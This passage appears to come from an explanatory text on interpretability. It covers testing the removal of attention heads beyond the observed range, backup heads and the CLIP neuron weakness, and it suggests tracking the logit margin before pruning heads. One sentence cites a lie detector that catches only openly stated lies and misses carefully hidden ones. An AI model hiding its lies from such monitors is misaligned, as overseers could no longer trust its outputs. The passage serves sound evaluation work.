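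The tests outside the range should change one of these conditions at a time. One obvious test is to remove several heads together, because backup heads can hide the importance of the heads they replace. The engineers should also try other kinds of text. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only detects when a model openly writes that it should lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on its original test and still miss every carefully hidden lie.

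However, engineers cannot test everything and may not think of the test that matters. In CLIP, researchers used their knowledge of the neurons to find a weakness that ordinary tests had missed. An unexplained regularity gives much less guidance on where to look, so engineers who rely on one need to test more widely and stay closer to the range in which they have seen it hold.

The engineers also need a warning sign for failures that the tests missed. The margin between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer is better for this than the number of correct answers, because it shows a loss earlier. Before deleting any heads permanently, the engineers should decide how far this margin may fall, measure it regularly on the text the model handles in use, and restore the heads if it falls further.
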